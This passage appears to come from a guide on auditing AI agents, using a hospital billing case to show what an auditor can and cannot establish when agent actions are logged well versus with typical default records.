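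### The same complaint with typical records

Suppose the hospital had kept common default settings. All three agents log in as svc-billing. The harness records each call's tool name and duration, but not its contents. The mail log has the sender, recipient, time and size of each message, and the database keeps only current values. IT staff who support the billing team can edit all these logs.

Here is what the auditor can establish in each case, following the five parts of a verdict:

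| Question | With good records | With typical records |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The email agent sent the diagnosis to the former insurer. | Someone using svc-billing sent that insurer a 3-kilobyte email. |
| In what circumstances? | A check had blocked an earlier draft, and the file had an outdated code. | Unknown. The blocked draft left no trace. |
| Did it comply? | No restriction applied, but the email went to the wrong company. | Undecidable without the email's text. |
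| Who was responsible? | Jones had authorized the run, and the error began at registration. | One of three agents, or a person with the password. |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | The hash matches an outside copy. | Nobody can show that the logs are unchanged. |

If the insurer kept the email and agrees to share it, the auditor can still confirm that the hospital disclosed the diagnosis. That would show the complaint was justified, and the hospital could then apologize and notify whoever it has to.

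But the auditor can't tell from the insurer's copy why the email went there. The file now contains only code 4471, so the auditor concludes that the agent ignored it. The hospital rewrites the agent's instructions and tests them on current records. The agent picks the right insurer every time, but it would have done so with the old instructions too, and the registration desk keeps entering outdated codes.
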